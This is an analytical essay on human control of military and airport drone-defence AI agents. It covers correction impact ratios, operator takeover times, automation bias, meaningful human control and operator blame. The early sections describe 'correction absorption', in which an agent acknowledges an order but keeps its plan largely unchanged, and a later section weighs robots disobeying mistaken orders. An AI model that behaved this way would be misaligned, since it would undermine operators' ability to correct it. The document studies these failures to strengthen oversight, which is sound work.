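An operator can override a drone without its agent's cooperation, because the operator's command replaces the agent's. An order to an agent built on a large language model is instead one more input, and its effect depends on how the agent interprets it and fits it into its plans.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which proposes a system for governing military AI agents, describes a failure called *correction absorption*. The agent formally accepts an order but adapts its existing plan so that its behaviour hardly changes. This needn't involve deception, since an agent that replans after every new input might treat the order as one consideration among many.

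To detect it, Sahoo proposes the *correction impact ratio*:

ratio = actual change in behaviour / intended change in behaviour

A ratio of 1 means that the order had its full effect, and a ratio near 0 means that the agent offset almost all of it. Before deployment, testers would give an agent standard corrections in simulated missions. The agent would need a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting the mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones. The second threshold seems low, because an agent could meet it by moving only three of the five drones that an operator had ordered away from a police patrol.

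Sahoo illustrates the measure with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data that suggest a valuable target nearby, and three drones begin treating the target as real. Five minutes later, the commander orders all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply fully. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target, so its ratio is 0.4.

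This ratio feeds into a *control quality score*, which is the lowest of six measures, each running from 0 to 1. The other five cover:

- how well the agent's reading of instructions matches the operator's meaning
- how closely its beliefs match the operator's
- how much of its allowance for irreversible actions is left
- how recently the agent and operator confirmed its status
- what share of the drones respond and behave consistently

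The score is the lowest of the six measures, so good results on five can't hide a bad one. As the score falls, software outside the agent restricts what the agent may do. Below 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 it switches to a preset safe behaviour. Enforcing the limits from outside matters because an agent that absorbs corrections might also absorb a request to restrict itself.

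In the scenario, the score drops to 0.58 and the restrictions take effect because of the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's, which is the lowest measure. The disobeyed order would not have triggered the restrictions on its own. The drone carried out two fifths of the order, and the system divides that ratio of 0.4 by the required 0.6 to get 0.67. This is above the 0.6 at which the measure triggers an alert, so if the beliefs had matched, the system would only have added monitoring. With these settings, the ratio has to fall below 0.36 before the alert goes off.

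The ratio also measures how much behaviour changed, not whether it changed in the right direction. If the drone had moved all its sensor time from the false target to an empty field instead of the crossing, the distance could still be about right and the ratio close to 1. Someone also has to specify the intended change as a number, which is easy for sensor time but much harder for an order like "be more careful near the bridge".

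Sahoo invented the scenario and all its numbers to show how the parts would fit together, and acknowledges that the measures need calibration on real systems. So the 0.4 is not evidence that any existing agent absorbs corrections, or of how often this happens. The proposal's idea of checking compliance continuously is useful because an agent that passes a test before deployment might respond less well to correction after hours of operating with bad data.

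An agent doesn't need language or planning to undo a correction, although Sahoo lists no counterpart to correction absorption in traditional automation. Suppose an operator at the airport wants a drone to stay away from a decoy for a minute. The drone flies to its waypoint as ordered, the agent resumes control, and after 24 seconds the drone is heading back to the decoy. Over the whole minute, the correction impact ratio is 0.4, the same as for the surveillance drone. The override worked and the agent didn't resist it, but the operator still has to notice that the drone has turned back.

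## Can operators notice errors in time and judge them well?

To stop a drone from returning to a decoy, an operator has to be watching the right drone, notice that it has turned, understand why that is a mistake, decide what to do, and give the order. If any step fails or takes too long, the override cannot prevent the mistake.

### A time budget for one override

In the earlier example, the intruder reaches the planned meeting point after 60 seconds and the drone needs 30 seconds to fly there, so the order has to go out within the first 30 seconds. Suppose a drone starts going the wrong way 10 seconds into the attack, and the operator responds like this:

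| Step | What the operator does | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | Looks round the map until they reach this drone | 5 seconds |
| Notice | Sees that it is turning away from where it should go | 3 seconds |
| Understand | Works out that it has misjudged the intruder's route | 6 seconds |
| Decide | Chooses which drone to send, and where | 3 seconds |
| Act | Selects the drone and places the waypoint | 2 seconds |

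The override works only if

time when the error becomes visible + the five delays + flight time ≤ time when the intruder arrives

Here that is 10 + 19 + 30 = 59 seconds, which leaves one second to spare. If every step takes one second longer, the drone arrives 4 seconds late and the intruder is 40 metres past the meeting point. The operator could choose a meeting point closer to the zone, but that leaves less room for a second attempt.

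These times are invented, but they show that an override can come too late even if the operator does nothing obviously wrong. The time available also depends on when the agent makes its mistake. If the drone flies sensibly for 20 seconds before making a mistake, the operator has 10 seconds left for all five steps.

An operator who acts before understanding the situation saves 6 seconds in this case, but is more likely to override a correct decision by the drone.

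### How long people take to step in

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving, because some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle and then prompt the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's prompt and the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way down.

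In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, which the review cites, Zhang and colleagues found an average time of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer in heavy traffic and when a demanding task had occupied them. Some drivers take far longer than the average, so a car that allowed everyone only the average time would put them in danger.

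The airport operator's 20 seconds is much longer than the average of under 3 seconds in these studies, but the studies start timing when the car requests a takeover, so they leave out the time a person needs to notice a problem unprompted. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, participants in a driving simulator worked on a memory task while the car drove at 100 kilometres an hour. The car requested a takeover 7 seconds, or about 194 metres, before it would reach a collision ahead. Participants didn't have to notice the problem themselves, because the request alerted them, or work out which vehicle was in trouble, because they had only one.

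Drivers who supervise a car's assistance system and take over without being asked are a closer match to policy correction. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of such takeovers on real roads. They examined 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, and left out those where the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

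They measured danger by *time to collision*, the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap that shrinks by 5 metres every second gives a time to collision of 6 seconds. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the gap was still closing when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

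The danger was already growing when the drivers stepped in, and brakes take time to work, so this doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. But it does show that taking over doesn't make the situation safe immediately. A fixed-wing drone can't turn round on the spot either, so an airport operator would have to allow for a similar delay after the click.

Wang and Zhou also built a model of how people brake and used it to simulate what a human driver would have done in the moments before a takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the assistance had let the car close in faster, relative to the distance left, than the simulated driver would have. Drivers may therefore notice errors partly by comparing the car's driving with their own. A drone operator who has never flown one by hand could not make this comparison.

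Every recording contains a takeover, so the recordings can't show how often drivers failed to step in when they should have. That rate matters more when an operator has to catch rare errors.

### Why a better agent is harder to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on factories and power stations, Bainbridge (1983) explained why such failures are likely. She pointed out that designers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to handle whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then gets the hardest cases, but automation has taken away the routine work that would have prepared them.

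She argues that physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have only a beginner's skill when taking over. Experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. She adds that operators take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

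Operators also need to know what is happening at the moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over in seconds has to act on very little information.

Citing Mackworth's experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

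The airport study didn't test this kind of attention. Each round lasted 30 to 40 minutes, but a new attack began about every minute, so there was always something to watch. At a real airport, months might pass between attacks. If there were one attack a month and the agents won 80 per cent of them, the operator would see a failure about every five months. If the agents won 95 per cent, as those trained on corrections did, the average gap would be 20 months. Better agents fail less often, which also leaves the operator less ready for each failure.

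Automation can also hide a problem until it is severe. An agent running a power grid might compensate for a failing generator by drawing on reserves, and the operator would see a steady supply until the reserves ran out. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Gradual failure gives a supervisor less to notice, although people usually consider it a strength.

Her most serious objection is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If a computer makes decisions because it makes them better than people do, the person monitoring it can't repeat its calculations in time to check them. They can only ask whether a decision seems acceptable, using the same judgement that the designers thought inadequate.

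This is a strong argument against correcting how an agent flies. If a drone turns left and the operator would have turned right, the agent's choice is probably better. The argument is weaker when the operator knows something that the agent doesn't. An operator who has heard that the approaching aircraft is a police patrol doesn't need to be a better pilot than the agent to know that the agent is chasing the wrong target. The operator can then recognize the error, but still has to be paying attention.

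*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, objects to treating variation in human performance as a defect to remove. It argues that few of the field's usual solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. Supporters of correction similarly say that people can handle what designers did not foresee, but people can adapt only to what they have noticed.

### Over-trust when lives are at stake

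An operator who notices a possible error still has to choose between their own judgement and the agent's. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to prefer one's own judgement to a machine's even when there is good reason to think the machine is more reliable.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested automation bias with simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers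 reminded participants beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random. Participants did not learn after a trial whether they had been right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
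| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9 per cent of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed its opinion as text in 65.1 per cent. They were more likely to defer if they had been unsure of their first answer or thought the robot was intelligent.

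Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the loss of accuracy was large, but the participants who changed their minds weren't necessarily being unreasonable. Suppose a participant is right 72 times in 100 and believes that the robot is right 80 times in 100, with independent mistakes. The participant would then expect to be right and the robot wrong in about 14 trials out of 100, and the reverse in about 22. On those figures the robot would be right in about 61 per cent of their disagreements, so it would be sensible to defer to it. The participants' mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was reliable.

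An airport operator would usually have some evidence of how well an agent performs, because developers test agents before using them. This evidence helps only if the situation resembles the tests. An agent that wins 95 per cent of ordinary attacks might lose nearly every attack with decoys, and an operator who relied on the 95 per cent figure would trust it when it most needed correcting.

People defer to advice less often when they can check the answer themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft, then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Overall, they changed it in 23 per cent of the trials with advice.

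People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI seemed the most willing to follow its advice. When given AI advice, they had an estimated 25 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer wasn't always an error.

#### Do soldiers do better?

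Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against a guide.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as knowledge of AI. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both.

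Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. This is plausible, but the cadets were also better at the task in practice, getting 77 per cent of rounds right against the public's 52 per cent. They took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but didn't compare cadets before and after any particular training, so the experiment can't show which part of the cadets' education helped, if any did.

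They also report that both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. This would mean that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion. However, a measure of algorithm aversion should include only trials in which the AI system contradicted the participant's first answer, and these figures seem to include others. The 702 members of the public did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45 per cent of them, which gives about 1,580 rounds with advice. The reported total is 1,592 trials, so it seems to include every such round. If so, someone who gave the right answer, heard the AI system agree, and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the true rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower.

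Better evidence of needless overrides comes from the bail judges and the clothing retailer's managers described earlier, many of whom made results worse by overruling an algorithm.

The aircraft test also couldn't measure how often people fail to act without a prompt, the error that matters most for correction, because participants always received advice before they could change an answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit. At the airport, an operator who misses an error gets no prompt, and the agent carries on.

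### Patriot and Vincennes

Both kinds of misjudgement have killed people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn, citing the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary among other sources, attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In their account, an error in an automated decision aid started a chain of human and machine failures, and the established practice of favouring the automatic settings made it worse.

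In terms of the five steps, the Patriot crews were watching and noticed the aircraft, but they did not understand what they saw because the system that was supposed to help them identify aircraft gave them the wrong identification. The practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings then made it less likely that anyone would correct the error at the next step.

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

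A general rule to trust the machine less might have saved the aircraft in 2003, but it would have given the crew of the Vincennes another reason to ignore the machine when it was right. Operators need a way to recognize the situations in which the machine is likely to be wrong, and they need to learn it before an emergency, while there is time.

### How many machines one person can watch

Noticing an error, the first step of a correction, takes longer when an operator supervises more machines. Suppose an operator checks drones in turn and spends 3 seconds on each. With five drones, a full round takes 15 seconds, so the operator takes 7.5 seconds on average to reach a new error. With 20 drones, a round takes a minute and the average delay is 30 seconds, which is all the time available in the airport example. Displaying the fleet as a group could shorten the delay, but might also hide a single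 drone's mistake.

How many machines one person can handle depends on the task and the controls. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which operators with extensive control tasks managed two drones well, but even experienced ones struggled with three in complex settings. Good agents that do the steering should let one person handle more.

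The number of drones may also change during an operation, as some crash or reinforcements arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones changed from clip to clip, by two in the first experiment and by 4 to 16 in the second.

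After a small decrease in the number of drones, people tended to rate their workload higher than when the number had stayed the same. For example, ten drones felt like more work after twelve than after ten. After a small increase, they rated it the same or lower. Accuracy hardly changed after either. When the number changed by eight or more, workload ratings differed little, but accuracy was worse after an increase and slightly better after a decrease.

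Hunt and colleagues interpret the first result as effort that lingers after a hard clip, and the second as a shock that resets the operator. A simpler explanation for the first is that people may anchor on the rating they just gave, so a 5 for twelve drones pulls the next rating up. The differences were modest, and each experiment had fewer than 20 participants. The drop in accuracy after a big increase is more relevant to an operation, because an attack may begin with many new objects appearing on the map at once.

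These results also show why workload ratings are a poor guide to how well someone is supervising. After the number of drones jumped by eight, operators were less accurate than when the number stayed steady, but they didn't report a matching rise in workload. Operators may therefore start to miss things without feeling that they are working harder.

A low workload rating, like those for correction in the airport study, is especially hard to interpret because it could mean that operators were relieved of tedious steering or that they had disengaged. Researchers could tell which by planting errors and measuring how many the operators catch and how quickly. If operators reported low workload but missed most of the errors, that would point to disengagement rather than relief.

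### Do alerts, advice and training help?

#### Alerts

Alerts are the obvious remedy for limited attention. Bainbridge thought they were essential because people can't watch for rare events unaided, but she also asked who would notice when the alerts themselves stopped working.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the agent improves. Suppose a monitor raises an alert for 90 per cent of an agent's errors and for 5 per cent of its correct decisions. If the agent makes 10 errors in 100 decisions, the monitor will raise 9 real alerts and about 4.5 false ones, so two alerts in three are real. If the agent improves to 1 error in 100, the monitor will raise 0.9 real alerts and about 5 false ones, so fewer than one in six is real. Operators then have good reason to ignore the alerts, even though the monitor works as well as before.

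Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers do better when a car gives them somewhat more time than they need to take over, but worse when it gives them far too much. For instance, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The researchers suggest that cars should predict how long each driver will take in the situation and add a buffer. A drone system could try this too, but it would first have to detect its own error early enough.

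#### An agent that advises the operator

Barr and colleagues tested software that advises a busy operator on what to do next. In their simulation, one person supervised six drones searching a town for missing people. The drones flew their own search patterns, but the operator had to confirm possible sightings, deal with breakdowns and adjust settings such as altitude. The software estimated the long-term effect of each available action and recommended up to three, which the operator was free to ignore.

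To train the agent, the researchers recorded people doing the task and varied their actions to generate about 1,000 artificial runs. Another group then did the task both with and without advice, half starting with it and half without it.

With advice, operators found 20 per cent more targets and searched 26.2 per cent more of the area. Their NASA-TLX workload scores were almost the same, 57.5 with advice and 58.9 without. The evidence for the increase in area searched is fairly strong (p = 0.002). The evidence for the increase in targets found is weaker, because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

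This is one of the more encouraging results for human supervision because the study measured performance as well as workload. Part of the benefit came from actions that operators otherwise neglected. They changed the search settings 6.75 times on average with advice and 2.25 times without. But most operators did as the agent recommended, and the study didn't test what happened when its advice was bad, which would be worth knowing given what Holbrook and colleagues found. The searching drones could also stop and wait for the operator after a likely sighting, while the airport drones have to keep flying.

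#### Showing operators where the agent is weak

A different approach is to teach operators about the agent before the operation starts. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, made short summaries of how a simulated self-driving car behaved. They deliberately gave the car a weakness in the leftmost of four lanes, where it only accelerated or only braked. It drove well in the other three.

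Each summary consisted of five recorded drives. To judge a candidate set, the researchers trained a simple model to imitate the car from those drives alone, then checked how well it predicted the car's actions in other drives. A set that taught the model well should also teach a person well. There were far too many possible sets to test, so a search program repeatedly combined the better ones.

The researchers showed 160 people either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary, then gave them pairs of paused driving scenes and asked which scene in each pair they would take control in. People who had seen a high-scoring summary were better at picking the scene in which the car was about to drive badly (p = 0.02).

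This bears directly on the problem raised by the Patriot and Vincennes cases, because it helps people learn when to distrust the agent without distrusting it in general. But the test was easy in other ways, since the scenes were paused, participants knew that one of the scenes might need a takeover, and they had only one car to think about. The summaries helped participants understand the agent and decide whether to take over, but the experiment didn't test whether they could watch the agent and notice errors. It also had no group that saw no summary, so it isn't clear how much even the better summaries help compared with none.

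A summary also cannot show weaknesses that don't appear in the recordings. If the airport agents had never encountered a decoy, no selection of their past flights would show the operator how they respond to decoys.

#### Practice

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Some operators may welcome this. She knew of one plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

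An airport could do this fairly cheaply, since the simulator that trained the agents could also train the operators and stage rare events such as decoys far more often than they happen in reality. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also warned against planting failures in the real system to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, since their operators learn the least from ordinary work.

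#### Changing the machine

Bainbridge argued that if operators have to check an agent's decisions in detail, the agent should make those decisions in a way and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. At the airport, the agent could commit to one target for several seconds and display it on the map, rather than being free to change course at every time step. The fleet might catch fewer intruders on its own, but the operator would spend less of the time budget working out what each drone was doing.

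Some processes can go wrong within seconds and without warning, too fast for an operator to step in. For these, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the system.

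## Does the power to override give a human real authority?

An operator can have a working override and still decide very little of what a fleet does. Islam and colleagues write that combining operators with agents should maintain "meaningful human control" in dangerous or critical operations. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it names the principle that people, not computers, should control decisions to use force and so bear moral responsibility for them. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle before anyone had worked out in detail what it required of designers.

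### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the detail. They started from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors when a person outside needs rescuing isn't responding to reasons, while someone acting under brainwashing is responding to another person's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for it.

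The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts behind them. Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. In one of their examples, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on what a system would do if the facts or the reasons were different.

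Suppose the drone approaching the airport were a police patrol. The agents alone would not hold back, because nothing in their inputs identifies a patrol. They might with an operator, but the operator has to know about the patrol, notice the chase, and give the order in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances of these are 90, 80 and 70 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps went well. The fleet then holds back with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. A fairly reliable person with a perfect override can therefore still leave a system that attacks about half of all patrols. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require responsiveness only on a sufficient number of occasions. What counts as sufficient depends on the setting, but half would be hard to defend here.

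Designers can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. An airport could likewise ground police drones during an alert so that the agents never encounter them.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who helps design or use the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may have been incapable of control when the car crashed, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

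Suppose the programmers know that the agents can't recognise a patrol, but assume the operator will deal with that. The operator accepts responsibility for the fleet, but believes the agents can recognise a patrol. Nobody then meets the tracing condition, because no one both knows about the limitation and accepts responsibility for the fleet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe nearly the same gap between programmers and military commanders. Giving the operator an override doesn't close this gap, though better training could.

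### The case that correction is enough

On the airport platform, the operator's command outranks the agent's, so an agent can't refuse it. The operator can give a command at any moment and for any reason, including one no designer thought of, which is a large part of what tracking requires. The fleet's acts can also be traced to an identifiable person on duty. Engineers can train later agents on recorded overrides, so one operator's judgement may influence attacks during someone else's shift.

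Supporters of correction can also answer the demand that a person decide on each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't think a person has to act close in time to an effect to control it. A commander who understands a weapon, and uses it only where it will behave as intended, could be in control without intervening during the attack. They doubt that commanders have this understanding yet. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to weigh before deployment, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could deactivate a drone immediately.

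Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes a similar shift in the wider debate, from a focus on the moment of attack to the whole life of a system, including design, testing and evaluation after use. On this view, an override is only one of the points where people exercise control. But Bode warns that a human added at the very end may be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decisions.

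### Is silence consent?

An attack of 200 time steps with five drones involves 1,000 turns. If the operator overrides three drones for 20 steps each, the operator chooses 60 of those turns and the agents choose the other 940. The operator's authority over the operation depends largely on how we interpret the turns the agents chose.

An operator who supervises five drones and is busy with one hasn't consented to what the other four do just by not overriding them. Silence does sometimes amount to consent. If the chair of a meeting reads out a proposal and asks for objections, the members who stay quiet have agreed to it, because they heard it, had time to speak and could easily have objected. A member who had left the room hasn't agreed to anything. The busy operator is like the absent member, because they aren't following what the other four drones are doing.

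I think delegation gives supporters a better answer.

A ship's captain who has decided that the helmsman should steer doesn't need to consent to each movement of the wheel. An operator can delegate turning in the same way, and a person's decision would then cover most of the 940 turns. But delegation covers only roughly what the person had in mind. Someone who delegates the interception of intruders hasn't approved the pursuit of a police patrol. The override exists for turns that nobody authorised, and the 940 may include a few of these.

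In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that a system acts without authority if it acts by default and completes an action before its supervisor can intervene. The commander then "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". Oktenli also points out that checking steps one at a time can miss their combined effect. Each of the five drones might make a reasonable turn towards a decoy, but together they would leave the northern approach open.

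His remedy is to treat a human's silence as refusal instead of consent. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits for a fixed time and aborts if no authorisation arrives. A mechanism outside the AI enforces the wait, so an enemy can't get round it by deceiving the AI. Reversible, low-stakes actions, such as moving to a new position, need no permission.

If the agents at the airport needed permission only to neutralise an intruder, the operator would have little time to answer. A drone that meets the intruder head-on closes at up to 20 metres a second and has to get within 10 metres to neutralise it. If it requested permission at 210 metres, the operator could have as little as 10 seconds.

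If the operator is busy for those 10 seconds, the intruder gets through, so aborting makes more sense for a strike near civilians than for the last defence of a terminal. Someone has to decide beforehand whether to risk a wrongful attack or a missed intruder, and that person may have more authority over the outcome than the operator on duty.

### Blame without control

The operator is also the easiest person to blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how the public and the press assign responsibility for such failures. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

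Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the automation handed primary control to the pilots and withdrew its usual protection against a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle between the wings and the airflow became so extreme that the computer treated the angle reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

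American headlines focused on the pilots, who had made a fatal mistake. But the pilots had also taken over without warning, with misleading signals, in aircraft that gave them little practice at flying by hand. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be judged to have failed. An airport system could have the same flaw if testers certify that its override works, because every mistake that nobody overrides would then count as the operator's.

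The same thing seemed to happen after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in automatic brakes, which would probably have prevented the collision. The driver was partly to blame, because she had been looking down, possibly at a television programme on her phone. But her job was to stay alert for a rare failure, which people do badly.

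Elish chose these accidents to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the software error before the public heard of it.

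This comparison is awkward for supporters of correction. The technicians escaped blame partly because they had no way to know about the fault. An airport operator can see every drone on a map and redirect any of them with a button, so it will always look as though they could have prevented the disaster. Adding an override may therefore increase an operator's share of the blame more than their control. A law that requires an override, as the EU's AI Act does for some civilian systems, doesn't by itself prevent this.

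### Should the human always prevail?

A human override can itself be a mistake. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the safety system automatically started pumps to cool the reactor. The operators wrongly thought there was too much water and switched the pumps off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Elish stresses that the control room had no direct display of the water level the operators needed to know. Even so, the reactor would have been less damaged if the system had kept the pumps running despite their command.

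Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when refusal pays. In their model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The chance of each order depends on its value Q to the person:

probability of an order ∝ exp(Q/β)

Here β measures how error-prone the person is. Suppose the right order is worth 2 and the only alternative is worth 0. The person gives the right order about 73 per cent of the time when β is 2, and about 88 per cent when β is 1.

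An obedient robot does as it is told, so it can never do better than the orders. Another kind of robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person cares about, then takes the action that best fits the estimate. Milli and colleagues call the difference the *autonomy advantage*:

advantage = expected value of the robot's action − expected value of the order

They prove that the advantage is never negative for an ideal robot of this kind, and that such a robot is fully obedient only if the person never errs. This is because the robot can still follow an order whenever that looks best, and a long record of orders helps it recognise a mistaken one.

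The proof assumes that the robot's model includes every feature the person cares about. When the researchers removed some of those features in simulation, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm and made the robot more obedient.

The airport agents are missing a feature in this sense, because they observe only distances. Suppose they could refuse orders, and an operator had ordered them to chase an approaching drone nineteen times. The twentieth time, the operator knows the drone is a patrol and orders them back. The agents would treat this order as a mistake and disobey it in the case where the operator's knowledge mattered most.

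Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether they fit its model. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This helped in their simulations, but it may not reveal a missing feature that matters in only one attack out of twenty. They advise that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err towards obedience for now.

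#### A machine that overrides the pilot

Fighter aircraft already carry a system that can take control from the pilot. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes an F-16 student who lost consciousness in a hard turn. His aircraft fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. It was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled it upright and pulled it into a climb.

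The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash looks imminent, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't, it flies the recovery itself and then returns control. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots since September 2014.

This is a narrow exception to the rule that the human prevails. The system has a single aim, which practically every pilot shares. It acts only at the last moment and hands back control within seconds. Its designers ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". One reason for such restraint is that pilots often ignore or disable safety systems that bother them needlessly, according to LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a study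 of similar systems for small civilian aircraft. They want the civilian version to work without any action by the pilot, who may be unconscious, but they also want a conscious pilot to be able to disconnect it at once.

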